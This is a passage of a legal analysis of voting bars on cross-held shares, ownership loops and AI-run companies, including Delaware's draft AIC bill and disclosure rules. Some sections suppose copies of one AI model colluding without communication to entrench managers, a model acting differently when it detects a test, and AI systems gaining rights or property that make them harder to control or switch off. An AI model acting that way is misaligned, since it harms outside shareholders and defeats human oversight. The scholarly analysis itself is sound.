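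A court might therefore be less sympathetic to a large stake that a board created to defeat a bid. But the main reasoning in *McDermott* does not depend on the size of the stake. Directors' duties are also internal affairs, so shareholders of a Panamanian company who complained of entrenchment would ordinarily have to rely on Panama's law on those duties. New York's highest court has since quoted the Delaware Supreme Court's reasoning with approval, which makes *Norlin* a less reliable guide even in New York.

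Under the doctrine, when companies in two countries own shares in each other, a different law governs the votes on each company's shares. Suppose a Delaware company, D, and an unregistered Panamanian company, P, each own 60 of the other's 100 shares.

| Votes | Law that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| P's 60 votes in D | Delaware | Barred, because D holds a majority of the votes in P |
| D's 60 votes in P | Panama | Allowed |

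D's outside shareholders can therefore elect D's board with 21 of their 40 shares, and that board controls P. Delaware's wording is not circular here, because Panamanian law lets D vote its 60 shares in P, which clearly gives D a majority in P. P's outside shareholders are not protected, because a voting bar protects only the owners of companies formed under the law that contains it.

The result is the same if P is an LLC, since a typical LLC statute would also let D vote. In a loop of majority stakes, a single company under Delaware law puts its outside shareholders in control of the whole loop, provided the court traces control from company to company. Managers who want to avoid this have to form every company in the loop under a permissive law. A single company under a strict law does not have this effect in a fully closed loop.

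Japanese and Korean law both limit voting only at the meetings of domestic companies, but a foreign subsidiary's legal form can also matter, as it did for Korea Zinc.

### Competition for registrations

LoPucki argues that governments cannot realistically prevent entities run by software, because they compete to register companies. A founder can form a company in any jurisdiction, wherever the company is located. The company can do business almost everywhere else and still be governed by the law of the place where it was formed. Delaware got more than a quarter of its revenue from registrations in 2005, so states like it have a strong reason not to drive companies away. LoPucki concludes that this competition leads towards "no meaningful regulation at all".

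LoPucki thinks software makes moving easier because it can copy itself into a new entity. Suppose a system has an entity in each of ten jurisdictions, and each jurisdiction is 90 per cent likely to ban such entities. On average, one entity would survive. If the ten decisions are independent, the chance that at least one survives is about 65 per cent.

Bayern reaches a similar conclusion without LoPucki's alarm. If one state allows cross-owned LLCs, other states will usually respect their internal arrangements. The two LLCs can also be formed in different states, which makes it harder for a challenger to get evidence or find a court with authority over both.

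The history of voting bars does not fit LoPucki's argument well. In 1987, after about a century of competition among states, the Delaware Supreme Court knew of no American jurisdiction that let a majority-owned subsidiary vote its parent's shares. Delaware, the most successful competitor, extended its ban in 2021. This is probably because companies need investors' money, and investors have some reason to avoid companies whose boards nobody can remove. Roberta Romano, a defender of the competition whom LoPucki cites, argued that it makes states sensitive to investors' concerns.

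That restraint is limited because companies can still incorporate in Panama or Bermuda. LoPucki cites a case in which a Bermuda company's subsidiaries could vote their shares in it and so protect it from hostile bids. In the McDermott reorganisation, holders of nearly 90 per cent of the Delaware company's shares offered to exchange them for shares in the Panamanian parent, even though the prospectus disclosed the voting arrangement. Investors may accept a weak voting rule in return for another benefit, such as a lower tax bill.

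The restraint disappears when a founder pays for the whole project and wants no other investors. No shareholder then has an interest in a strict law, and the founder can choose the most permissive one. LoPucki's argument is therefore much stronger for pairs like X and Y than for companies that raise money from the public.

### German, Swiss and British forms

A founder faces more obstacles outside the United States. In *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017), Bayern, Burri and colleagues examined whether software could run a German, Swiss or British entity without human owners.

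A German GmbH can lose its last member, for example by acquiring all its own shares or by inheriting them from its only owner. German scholars have debated the resulting *Kein-Mann-GmbH*, or no-man company, since 1915. Most now think it can exist only for a transitional period before dissolution. One of their main objections is that the company has no body able to make decisions. Bayern and colleagues suggest that software could make them, but a GmbH's directors must be natural persons.

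Under Swiss law, which is clearer, a corporation may not own all its own shares, because it can't vote them and nobody else could vote at the annual meeting. Bayern and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a subsidiary that owns all its parent's shares. Japan's ordinance instead gives the holder its votes back when nobody else can vote. The Swiss rule is better for preventing closed loops, because it forbids structures that leave nobody to vote.

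A Swiss foundation has no members, so nobody can own it and a test based on majority ownership cannot apply. If a founder had a foundation hold a company's shares, the chain of ownership would end with the foundation instead of forming a loop. The foundation must have a purpose that benefits someone, a board of at least three people and, with some exceptions, permanent government supervision. Software could do most of the foundation's work, but it would have less freedom than in an American LLC.

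In Britain, a company needs at least one human director, but a limited liability partnership (LLP) need not have a board. Its members can be companies, and they can agree to treat a software system's decisions as the LLP's own. Bayern and colleagues think such an agreement would work, but they regard an LLP without members as unstable because a creditor could have it wound up. An LLP must have at least two members, so X and Y alone could not copy the American technique. Three LLPs might manage it if each had the other two as its members, but a British court would have to accept the arrangement.

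The requirement for a human director puts a person in charge but, unlike a voting bar, gives outside shareholders no power over that person. LoPucki points out that firms sell the services of *nominee directors*, who agree to follow instructions, and that two people each held more than 4,000 directorships. The law generally requires directors to use their own judgment, but enforcement is weak. Swiss law gives directors more reason to be careful, because a court might hold them liable for the software's decisions as if they were their own. But Bayern and colleagues note that a shareholder could agree to cover the director's losses.

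## AI-run firms and common control without shareholding

A company loses its votes in another company when the other company owns enough of it, which can mean a majority, a quarter or a tenth, depending on the rule. But one AI system, or many copies of it, could run dozens of firms that own very little of one another, and those firms might still vote together. Rules on agreements between shareholders are the most likely to apply to them.

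### What the law now allows

Few company laws stop directors from letting software make business decisions, including how to vote the company's shares in other firms. Even where the law requires human directors, as in Britain and for a German GmbH, those directors can follow the software's advice every time. American founders can also use LLCs whose operating agreements defer to software. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, cites a 2023 paper in *Science* arguing that several states already leave room for companies run by AI.

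John Nay, who co-wrote that paper, is the chief executive of Norm Ai. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) sets out a plan for a legal form for AI-run firms. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state and would administer the trial.

### Delaware's draft bill

The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill of 2 June 2026, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), in which an AI agent manages the business without routine human supervision. AICs would operate in a *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised trial in which officials can exempt participants from some of the usual rules.

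Each AIC would have exactly one member, which the draft defines as a living person or a Delaware corporation, LLC, limited partnership or statutory trust. During the trial, the applicant would have to be both the member and an entity formed in Delaware, so an individual could own an AIC only through another entity. The member would choose the AI agent and could change its training and abilities or dissolve the AIC, which is far more direct power than a shareholder has who can only vote for directors. An AIC that lost its member would dissolve, so the draft could not be used to create anything like Bayern's zero-member LLC.

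The draft also refers to a "member representative", a living person the member designates to act for it. The AIC would have to give this person's contact details to its registered agent, which accepts legal papers on the AIC's behalf. The representative would accept the jurisdiction of Delaware's courts, but would not have to own any part of the business or approve the AI agent's decisions.

One sentence in the draft deals directly with ownership loops: "An AIC may not be the member of an AIC." This would stop two AICs from being each other's members, as Bayern's LLCs X and Y are, but it covers only direct membership. A founder who owns two Delaware LLCs, P and Q, could have P form AIC 1 and Q form AIC 2, then sell P to AIC 2 and Q to AIC 1. Each AIC would then have an LLC as its member, as the draft requires, but the four entities would be owned entirely by one another.

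The draft's transfer rules would not prevent this. They require a member selling its interest in an AIC to sell all of it to one eligible buyer and to name the buyer in a public filing. Here the interests in the AICs are not transferred, and only the owners of P and Q change.

During the trial, officials could probably stop the arrangement. A committee would have to approve each application and could attach conditions. The secretary of state could order an AIC to dissolve if there were reasonable grounds to believe that its member was acting against public policy. These safeguards depend on officials noticing the loop and objecting to it, and they would disappear if legislators later made AICs permanent without the sandbox. A requirement that every chain of ownership end with a living person would be more reliable.

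The draft has no rule on whether an AIC may hold shares in other companies. It would let an AIC pursue any lawful purpose except banking and do whatever is "necessary or convenient" within its filed purpose. Apparently, then, an AIC formed to invest could buy shares, and its AI agent would vote them.

An AIC would not help a corporation avoid section 160(c). If corporation C is the member of an AIC that owns C's shares, C controls the AIC, because C can replace the AI agent or dissolve the AIC. The 2021 amendment on non-corporate holders should then bar the AIC from voting those shares. The amendment would not affect ten AICs with ten different parent companies, where each AIC holds a few per cent of the other nine parents.

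A state committee studying business uses of AI proposed the draft act, Spotlight Delaware reports, but nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly by 19 November, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). It would need a three-fifths vote in each house to pass. The trial would last 30 months, and the act would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it.

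Congress may intervene first. On 26 October 2026, James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about safety assessments and the role of industry. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that he warned the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. The main dispute concerns liability, and who may own an AIC has attracted much less attention. If an AIC had adequate capital, its member would generally not have to pay the AIC's debts, except in cases of fraud, wilful lawbreaking or business that the member should have known was outside the AIC's purpose. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called this protection too generous.

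### Argentina's proposal and the bans on AI personhood

*Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) recounts that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed "non-human corporations" in a *Financial Times* article in June 2026. These companies would have no human managers, and Milei regarded limited liability as a condition for their existence. The investment bill that the government filed did not include the proposal, which therefore offers no rules on who could own such a company or how it could vote.

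Idaho and Utah have laws against AI personhood, but these probably affect neither Bayern's LLCs nor an ordinary company run by software. The company is a legal person whether or not its managers use AI. It owns the shares and casts the votes, so the software needs no legal rights of its own.

A ban aimed at companies would have to regulate who manages them. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 comes closer to doing this, because it would also bar AI systems from serving as directors, officers or managers. Even under that bill, a human director could still adopt every recommendation an AI system makes.

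Denying AI legal personhood may make common control slightly harder to deal with. Laws on control and disclosure generally apply to "persons". If one model runs ten firms, a court cannot treat the model as a person who controls all ten. The court has to look for a company or human with that power, and there may not be one.

### Copies and sister companies

In *The Rights Monster* (2026), neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, oppose legal personhood for current AI systems. In a summary published on 2 December 2026, *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, Hoel distinguishes two routes to personhood, "natural" for humans and "juristic" for companies. Juristic personhood matters for voting because a firm can own shares without being conscious.

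In discussing machine corporations, Hoel and Aguirre argue that copying and sister companies would weaken the sanctions that restrain ordinary companies. If a court dissolved one of ten firms that run on the same model, the model would still be running the other nine, and somebody could start another the next day. A human manager whose firm was dissolved would lose a job and perhaps a reputation.

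*AI Rights with an Off-Switch (2026)* argues that each company run by an AI already has an off-switch, because states create companies and can dissolve them by due process. Dissolution can also hurt a company's owners, which gives them a reason to supervise the software. But the state would have to find and dissolve every firm the model runs, and a fully closed ownership loop has no outside owners to hurt.

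AI copies also cost little to make and are hard to count. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an AI agent can now create others without registering them or recording the legal authority under which each one acts. Claudio Zucca similarly argues about companies, in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so owners can divide a business among many with little capital each. A capital requirement for each entity then becomes ineffective. Many of these entities may also run on one model, so a single defect can cause harm in all of them at once.

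Zucca is concerned with compensation for harm, but a shared model can affect votes in the same way. If a model tends to favour sitting managers, every firm that uses it may tend to vote for them. Shareholders of one firm can replace its managers or its software, but this does not change how the other firms vote.

Hoel and Aguirre want any such firm to be registered, to have an identifiable person in control, and to make decisions that people can read. A challenger could then ask that person why the firm voted as it did and whether anyone had discussed the vote. Registration would also show if the same person controlled all ten firms.

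The requirement would be less effective if each firm named a different person and all ten approved whatever the model recommended, because every firm would comply and the ten firms would still vote alike. *How to Count AIs* proposes the *A-corp*, a company run by AIs and ultimately owned by humans, which has a similar limit. It connects the acts of many models and copies to particular owners, which helps people who are harmed find someone to sue. But owners who have never met may use the same model. To expose common control, a register would also have to record which system decides each firm's votes and who can change that system's instructions.

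### The case for giving AI systems some rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that some legal rights for AI would make people safer. They consider advanced AI systems whose goals differ from ours. If people can switch off such a system or change its goals at will, and it could seriously harm them, each side has a reason to disable the other first. The situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma because both sides would be better off at peace, but neither can rely on the other's restraint.

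Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs. Humans and AIs could then trade repeatedly, so each side would have more to lose by attacking the other. A promise not to switch a system off would be less effective, because it would create no continuing gains and people might not keep it.

Much depends on whether AI systems want things they can get through trade, and whether they would keep trading once they could take what they wanted. An AI that no longer needed people would have little reason to remain peaceful. Hoel and Aguirre would add that a system could also use property and contracts to become harder to control.

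The two positions conflict less over voting than over personhood. Trade requires contracts and property but not votes in companies, so a legislature could let AI systems own nonvoting shares. If it let them own voting shares, existing bars on voting would not apply. For example, if an AI owned 30 of the 100 shares in the company it managed, Delaware's rule would not stop it from voting them, because the rule covers only shares that belong to the company or to an entity the company controls. Managers may ordinarily vote shares they have bought with their own money, as Speiser did with his 10 per cent of Health-Chem. Courts would also have to decide whether ten copies of the AI with 3 shares each were ten shareholders or one.

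### Ten firms and one model

Common control can arise without any new rights. Suppose ten listed firms have each issued 100 shares, and each firm owns 4 shares in each of the others. Each firm is then 36 per cent owned by the other nine and 64 per cent owned by outside shareholders. All ten firms use the same commercial model to run the business and vote their shares. The firms make no agreement and exchange no messages about votes, but every copy of the model always votes to keep the other firms' management.

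If all 64 outside shares are voted, opponents of a board need 51 of them, or about 80 per cent. If only 40 are voted, opponents need 39, and if fewer than 37 are voted, they cannot win.

The voting bars hardly affect this group. Delaware, California, Japan, Korea, Germany and France all allow reciprocal stakes of 4 per cent. Only Italy has a lower limit, which is 3 per cent for most listed companies. At first, that limit would remove one vote from whichever firm in each pair crossed it second. A challenger would have to rely on rules about control or coordination.

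### Control and dominant influence

A challenger using the European rule on controlled companies would have to show that firm A has dominant influence over firm B. A's 4 shares are far too few for that, so the challenger would have to argue that the shared model gives A this influence. But A has no power over B's copy of the model, because B's owners can change the copy's instructions or buy another model without asking A.

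The model's developer more plausibly has influence over all ten. In Germany, that influence probably would not count as control. The Federal Court of Justice held in 1984 that dominant influence must have a basis in company law, so a lender or supplier does not control a company merely because the company depends on it. Italian law also covers dominant influence that comes from particular contractual ties, which might include a software contract on unusual terms.

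Even if a court found that the developer controlled all ten firms, the voting bars would not apply, because they only stop a subsidiary from voting its parent's shares. The ten firms would be sister companies, and the law generally lets sister companies vote each other's shares because their common parent could choose both boards anyway. But the developer here might own no shares, in which case that reason for allowing the votes would not apply.

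A more promising argument is that the other nine firms jointly control each firm. In 1974, the German Federal Court of Justice accepted that several enterprises can jointly control a company, and that their cooperation can rest on factual circumstances as well as on a contract. German commentators generally accept that having the same people in charge of each enterprise can be enough, but that parallel interests are not. A challenger could argue that nine firms run by one model have the same leadership in every relevant respect.

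If the argument succeeded, all 36 friendly votes in each firm would disappear. The challenger would have to prove that the nine regularly outvoted everyone else and that their cooperation was stable. A long voting record could show the first. Stability would be harder to prove, because a firm can change its software supplier more easily than two companies with the same managing director can separate. A court would probably want evidence that the firms rarely changed suppliers, or that someone outside them could direct all the copies.

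### Rules on shareholders who act together

American securities law treats investors as a group if they agree to act together in buying, holding, voting or selling a company's shares. A group that holds more than 5 per cent of the shares must disclose its stake. The agreement can be informal, and a challenger can prove it with circumstantial evidence. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces these rules, confirmed in 2023 that a group can exist without an express agreement. But shareholders who independently vote the same way are not a group.

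The nine firms hold 36 per cent of the tenth, well above the threshold, so the outcome depends on proving an agreement. Identical votes would be some evidence of one, but they would also have an innocent explanation, because copies of one model often give the same answer to the same question without any contact.

The challenger might do better against the developer. Under the same rules, a person who can direct how shares are voted counts as their beneficial owner, even without a financial interest in them. If the developer can tell the model how to vote, it arguably has voting power over 36 per cent of each firm and must disclose it. The challenger would not have to prove any agreement among the firms. The developer would reply that it sets only the model's general behaviour and that each customer decides how to use it. That seems a good answer if the model follows its customers' voting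 policies, but a poor one if the developer has trained it to favour existing managers or can override customers' instructions.

Japan's disclosure rule has a similar gap. Shareholders are joint holders if they have agreed to buy, sell or vote shares together. The law also treats some related holders, such as a parent and its subsidiary, as joint holders without an agreement, but the ten firms have no such relationship.

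Proving that shareholders form a group would achieve less than barring them from voting, since it mainly leads to disclosure. In a 2008 case over the railway company CSX, a federal judge in New York found that two investment funds had broken American disclosure rules, but concluded that precedent did not allow him to stop them from voting their shares. Outside shareholders would learn from the disclosure that 36 of the 100 votes were likely to go the same way in every contest, but they would still need 51 of the 64 outside shares to win.

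Legislators could remove the need for an agreement, but a broad rule against parallel voting would catch many investors who had simply reached the same view of a bad board. A Delaware case shows the danger. The Williams Companies had a *poison pill*, a defence that heavily dilutes any shareholder whose stake passes a set level. The pill combined the stakes of shareholders who knowingly acted in parallel towards a common goal, even without an agreement. The Delaware Court of Chancery blocked it in 2021, partly because it could deter shareholders from ordinary discussions about the company.

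### Promises to support the board

Section 136(2) of Germany's Stock Corporation Act comes closer to addressing entrenchment. It voids any contract that obliges a shareholder to vote as directed by the company, its boards or an enterprise the company controls, or to vote for whatever the boards propose. The rule applies to shareholdings of any size.

The challenger would have to prove a binding promise, and the ten firms have made none. A software licence might contain one, for example if it required each customer to let the model support the boards' proposals. The second part of the rule could then make that term void, even though the developer is not the company whose shares are involved. A model that always supports the board because of its training does not create a binding promise.

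The remedy is also limited, because Section 136(2) frees the shareholder from its promise but does not stop it from voting for the board voluntarily. If all ten firms had signed void contracts, their copies could still vote as before.

### Delaware's vote-buying cases

Delaware courts can also set aside the result of a vote. In *Schreiber v. Carney* (1982), the Court of Chancery described vote buying as an agreement by a shareholder to vote as someone else directs in return for a personal benefit. Such agreements are not automatically illegal, but the court rejects those meant to defraud or disenfranchise other shareholders and reviews the rest for fairness.

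In *Crown EMAK Partners v. Kurz* (2010), the Delaware Supreme Court considered a purchase of shares that could decide who controlled a marketing company. The court found no improper vote buying because the buyer had acquired the economic interest in the shares as well as the votes, and so would gain or lose with their value as other shareholders would.

*Kurz* appears to help the ten firms, because each owns its 4 shares outright and so bears the loss if the company it votes in has poor managers. But firm B's managers may gain more from A's support at B's own election than B loses on its 4 per cent stake in A if A is badly run. B may therefore not vote as an ordinary investor would, even though its votes are formally tied to an economic interest.

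Delaware judges have been stricter when managers offer something in return for support. In *Portnoy v. Cryo-Cell International* (2008), the Court of Chancery ordered a new election after management privately promised a large shareholder another board seat in return for help winning. If A's managers promised to vote A's shares in B for B's managers in return for B's votes, a challenger could make a similar argument, since the votes belong to A and its managers have no right to trade them for their own jobs.

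The ten firms have made no such exchange. The challenger would need evidence that B's support depended on A's, such as a record in which B's copy gives A's likely vote as its reason for supporting A. The table shows what each rule would require.

| Rule | What the challenger would have to prove | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joint control in Germany | The nine regularly outvote the rest and have a stable basis for acting together | Votes barred |
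| American group rule | An agreement, which can be informal | Disclosure above 5% |
| American beneficial ownership rule | The developer can direct the votes | Disclosure above 5% by the developer |
| Japanese joint-holder rule | An agreement to use votes together | Disclosure above 5% |
| Germany's section 136(2) | A binding promise to support the company or its boards | Promise void, votes still count |
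| Delaware vote buying | A bargain for votes that unfairly harms other shareholders | A court can set the vote aside |

On the facts given, probably none of these rules would change the result of an election. The German argument about joint control could, but only if a court treated one model as common leadership.

### Human managers who favour each other

Human managers can produce the same result. Ten firms run by people might always have supported one another because their managers believe respectable companies do so. These managers have no agreement either, and the law would ordinarily let them vote. A legislature that objects only to the AI version therefore has to explain why that version is worse.

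Copies of one model are less likely to stop voting together than ten human managers, as long as the copies have similar instructions. The managers have separate careers and opinions, so one may quarrel with another or accept a good offer from a bidder, and each new chief executive may bring different habits. But a developer can change all the copies with one update, so a group that looked permanent could reverse its votes overnight. Outside shareholders therefore depend on a developer they did not choose.

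Copies could also cooperate without communicating, which people can rarely do. One copy may work out that the others have the same training and face the same choice, and so will probably decide as it does. It then supports their managers because it expects them to support its own. Lawyers normally look for some communication or conduct by which people commit themselves to each other, and a copy's correct prediction about the others is neither.

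In one respect, favouritism is easier to prove with an AI model than with a human manager, because a court-appointed expert could run the model on the same election many times with the facts changed. If it supported a poor board only when told that the board used the same model, that would be good evidence of favouritism. The test would work only if the expert had the version and instructions used in the actual vote, and the model might behave differently if it detected the test.

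Delaware's draft bill would help a challenger a little if the ten firms were AICs. The bill presumes that an AI agent knows any fact it can derive from its abilities and training, and that it intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions. It also requires the agent to document those actions. A challenger could therefore establish that each agent knew about the pattern and intended to protect the other boards, but this would not by itself establish an agreement between them.

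American competition law already has one rule based on who runs companies, regardless of who owns them. Section 8 of the Clayton Act generally bars a person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations above a certain size. One person therefore could not openly run ten large competing firms. A model that advises ten different human directors is probably outside the rule, because it holds no office and is not a person.

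### A bar based on who decides the vote

A voting bar could work in a similar way. If the system that manages A also decides how B votes its shares in A, those shares would carry no vote at A's elections. The bar would follow the reasoning in *Ex parte Holmes*, where the judges objected to managers using votes they controlled to keep themselves in office. It would apply to stakes of any size and require no proof of an agreement.

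It is difficult to define when two firms are run by the same system. If three or four models dominate the market, thousands of unrelated firms will use the same one, with different instructions and for different purposes. A rule that barred a firm from voting its shares in any other firm using the same model would disenfranchise investors that have no wish to protect the other firm's managers. A narrower rule could apply only when the same person can direct both firms' systems, or when tests show that the model favours managers who use it. This rule would cover fewer firms but do far less harm to ordinary shareholders.

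B could keep its votes if they were cast by an independent person who could disagree with the model without losing the job. The bar on voting could also apply only to elections of directors, as in Germany for listed companies with reciprocal holdings, so that B could still vote to protect its investment in a merger.

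## Who can enforce the voting limits

A voting bar has no effect until somebody applies it, even if it clearly covers a block of shares. No official determines beforehand which shares may vote. Whoever runs the meeting or counts the votes first decides whether the bar applies, and the result stands unless someone with the right to sue challenges it in court.

### The count at the meeting

Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings of stockholders*, a listed corporation must appoint at least one inspector before each shareholder meeting. The inspectors, who swear to be impartial, work out how many votes each share carries and count the ballots, so they are usually the first people to apply section 160(c). When they check ballots and proxies, they may generally look only at those documents and the corporation's regular books and records. If A owns 60 per cent of B, A's books should show it. They are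 less likely to show that A dominates B through a chain of other companies, or which AI system decides how B votes.

These rules ordinarily do not apply to a corporation whose voting stock is neither listed nor quoted and has no more than 2,000 registered holders. In such a corporation, the person presiding over the meeting usually decides who may vote. A loop set up by one founder would normally consist of companies of this kind.

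The chair's initial decision on who can vote matters because it can last a long time, as it did when Korea Zinc's chair stopped Young Poong from voting in March 2025. A decision to count votes that the law bars can also last. In both cases the losing side has to sue, while the directors who won run the company and can usually spend its money on their defence.

### Going to court in Delaware

A board that fears losing an election might not hold one. Section 211 lets any shareholder or director ask the Court of Chancery to order an annual meeting once it is 30 days late or, if the company set no date, 13 months after the last one. The eligible shares represented at that meeting form a quorum, whatever the company's charter provides, so nobody can block the meeting by staying away.

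In *Speiser v. Baker*, the parties cited no Delaware case in which a judge had refused such an order after the shareholder proved these facts. The Delaware Supreme Court has since upheld one such refusal, in a 2020 opinion on Hawk Systems, a Florida-based company, because of the case's "unique facts". When Fuqi International ignored an order to hold a meeting, a court appointed a receiver with authority to hold it, according to Morris James' *Delaware Business Litigation Report*.

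If the chair has already counted B's 60 votes at a meeting of A's shareholders, the natural remedy is an action under section 225. Any shareholder or director, or an officer whose position is in dispute, may ask the court to decide who was validly elected. The court can rule on whether a shareholder had the right to vote, and can order a new election if the old one was invalid.

These cases move quickly. In *Kurz v. Holbrook* (2010), two rival groups delivered written votes at the marketing company EMAK between 18 and 21 December 2009. On 9 February, after a trial, the Delaware Court of Chancery decided who sat on the board and left the other claims for later. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed part of the ruling in April, about four months after the vote.

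The challenger still has to prove that A holds a majority of the votes in B. Section 220 gives shareholders a right to see company records, but legislators narrowed that right in March 2025. The shareholder list remains fairly easy to get, because the company has to show that the request has an improper purpose. For other records, the shareholder must describe the purpose and the records "with reasonable particularity", and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. The court can then normally order only nine kinds of document, including board minutes, papers given to the board and three years of annual financial statements. To get anything else, the shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records are necessary and essential.

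The narrower list probably makes little difference to a challenger when the case involves a simple pair of companies. A's accounts and board minutes should show a majority stake in B, and in *Speiser* the accounts already treated the disputed shares as treasury stock. The change does more harm when the challenger must prove cooperation. Evidence that two boards traded votes, or that one firm's AI agent supported another's managers because it expected support in return, is likely to be in messages and system logs, which are not among the nine kinds of records on the list.

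An early decision shows that even an easy case can be slow. In *Moran v. UNation, Inc* (Wright, 2025), the former chief executive of an events company, who was also its largest outside shareholder, demanded records on 2 May 2025. The company refused and then failed to defend the lawsuit. Wright, a magistrate of the court, granted nearly everything on 22 December. Because of the default, Wright took the shareholder's factual claims as true, so the decision is a poor guide to how heavy the new burden will be when a company resists. *The Delaware Supreme Court Issues a 3-2 Split Decision Allowing Post-Demand Evidence* (Rosenello and Brown, 2026) reports a ruling that helps shareholders slightly by allowing judges, in exceptional circumstances, to consider evidence that arose after the shareholder asked for the records.

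### Suits to annul a resolution

German, Japanese and Korean law set short deadlines for challenging a resolution. Section 225 of Delaware's General Corporation Law sets no deadline, but a judge may reject a challenge brought after an unreasonable delay.

| Law | Who may sue over an election | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Any shareholder or director; an officer whose position is in dispute | None in section 225 |
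| Germany | A shareholder who bought before the agenda was published and had an objection recorded at the meeting; a shareholder wrongly kept out; the management board | One month |
| Japan | A shareholder, director, auditor or certain other officers | Three months |
| Korea | A shareholder, director or auditor | Two months |

Under the German rules, a shareholder who learns in July that two companies voted each other's shares in a May supervisory board election is too late to have the election annulled. Even an earlier challenge would have required an objection at the meeting. The shareholder can object at the next election, but that could be about five years away, because board members can serve that long.

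Even if the chair counted barred votes, a court in any of the four systems will ordinarily leave the election alone if the same candidates would have won without them. None of the four lets a creditor, an employee or a public official bring one of these suits.

### What ownership records show

A shareholder list covers only one company, so an investor has to combine several lists to find a loop. Suppose five companies form a circle, and each owns 40 of the 100 shares in each of the next two. An investor with one share in company 1 can find out that companies 4 and 5 together own 80 of its shares, but not who owns companies 4 and 5. Section 220 extends to the records of a company's subsidiaries, but companies 4 and 5 are not subsidiaries of company 1. To get their lists, the investor would have to become a shareholder in each of them, which is easy if they are publicly traded and may be impossible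 if they are private.

The register of a listed American company mostly names Cede & Co., which stands for a central depository that holds the shares for banks and brokers, who hold them for their clients, as the Delaware Court of Chancery explained in *Kurz*. Stakes too small to need disclosure, like those of Iwai's 52 companies, may not appear in any record that an ordinary shareholder can see.

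Governments have also created registers of *beneficial owners*, the people who ultimately own or control a company, mainly to fight money laundering. The American register began in 2024 under the Corporate Transparency Act, which required companies to report anyone who owned at least a quarter of the company or had substantial control over it. The reports went to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, and were not public. Because the reports named people but not the companies in between, an official would have had to infer a closed loop from reports that listed managers but no owners.

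Even beneficial ownership reports to FinCEN now cover few companies. The reporting requirement originally covered about 32 million, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, 2026). The Treasury exempted domestic companies in March 2025, which left about 20,000 foreign ones, and made the exemption permanent in August 2026. The remaining companies do not have to report owners who are US persons. FinCEN will also delete the information it already holds about US persons, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026).

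The exemption may not last. Singh's *Trump administration sued over rollback of corporate ownership reporting rules* (2026) reports that 21 states and the District of Columbia sued in October 2026 to overturn it, arguing that the executive cannot repeal a law by making a rule. *Attorney General Ellison sues to block Trump Administration’s gift to fraudsters* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) calls the rule a "gutting" of a bipartisan act. Two county prosecutors have also sued, according to *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law* (CBS News, 2026).

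New York's similar act, which took effect in January 2026, does not fill the gap. Sidley's *New York LLC Transparency Act Took Effect January 1, 2026* (2026) explains that the act covers only LLCs formed outside the United States because the governor vetoed an amendment. Banks must still ask many corporate customers who owns them, so a bank that serves companies in an ownership loop may know more about the loop than any official does.

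In the European Union, a company must try to identify the people who ultimately own or control it, and a stake above 25 per cent is the usual sign. If it finds nobody after exhausting every means, it may name a senior manager instead under Directive 2015/849. A company in a fully closed ownership loop can therefore comply by naming a manager who owns no shares. Its entry may look the same as that of an unlisted company with fifty small shareholders, which also has no owner above the threshold.

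A new EU regulation, due to apply from July 2027, should make both practices easier to investigate. A company that finds no beneficial owner will have to declare this, explain why, and name its senior managers. An official could then collect the declarations and check whether the companies own shares in one another, directly or indirectly.

The British register is more useful for finding loops because anyone can search it and it records companies as well as people. If two British companies each own 60 per cent of the other, each company's entry names the other. But the threshold is again more than 25 per cent, so five companies with 20 per cent stakes would not appear in one another's entries.

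### Down to the last outside share

A voting bar gives outside shareholders, if any remain, a good reason to sue. If A and B each own 60 of the other's 100 shares and B cannot vote its shares in A, 21 of the remaining 40 shares are a majority. A lawsuit may then be a cheap way for an investor with 21 shares to win control of A. Suing is less attractive to an investor with one share, who would have to start and pay for the case while the other outside shareholders got nearly all the benefit.

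Ownership loops can therefore go unchallenged for years. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery, no public shareholder of Health-Chem had complained about its structure before Speiser and Baker went to court. Several then asked to join the case. Outsiders may get fewer chances to join such a case when copies of one AI system run every company in the loop.

Barring cross-held shares from voting gives each outside share more power as the number of outside shares falls. If A and B each own 99 of the other's 100 shares, and the law bars those votes, the owner of the one remaining share in A can elect its entire board. A's managers therefore have a strong incentive to arrange for B to buy that share, and its owner can ask a very high price. If the owner sells, no one can vote any of A's shares.

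### When no share may vote

Suppose two Delaware corporations each own all of the other's shares, and a court reads section 160(c) as barring both from voting those shares. No shares in either company would then be entitled to vote, so neither could reach a quorum. A quorum is normally a majority of the shares entitled to vote, and by-laws cannot reduce it below a third. A court can order a meeting under section 211, but nobody could vote at it.

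When an election has no voters, the sitting directors stay in office. A Delaware director ordinarily serves until a successor is elected, and under section 211 a failure to elect directors doesn't dissolve the company or invalidate what it does. If a director dies or resigns, the remaining directors can ordinarily choose a replacement, even if only one is left, so the board can fill its own vacancies indefinitely. If the last director leaves, any officer or shareholder can ask for an election, but that election would also have no voters.

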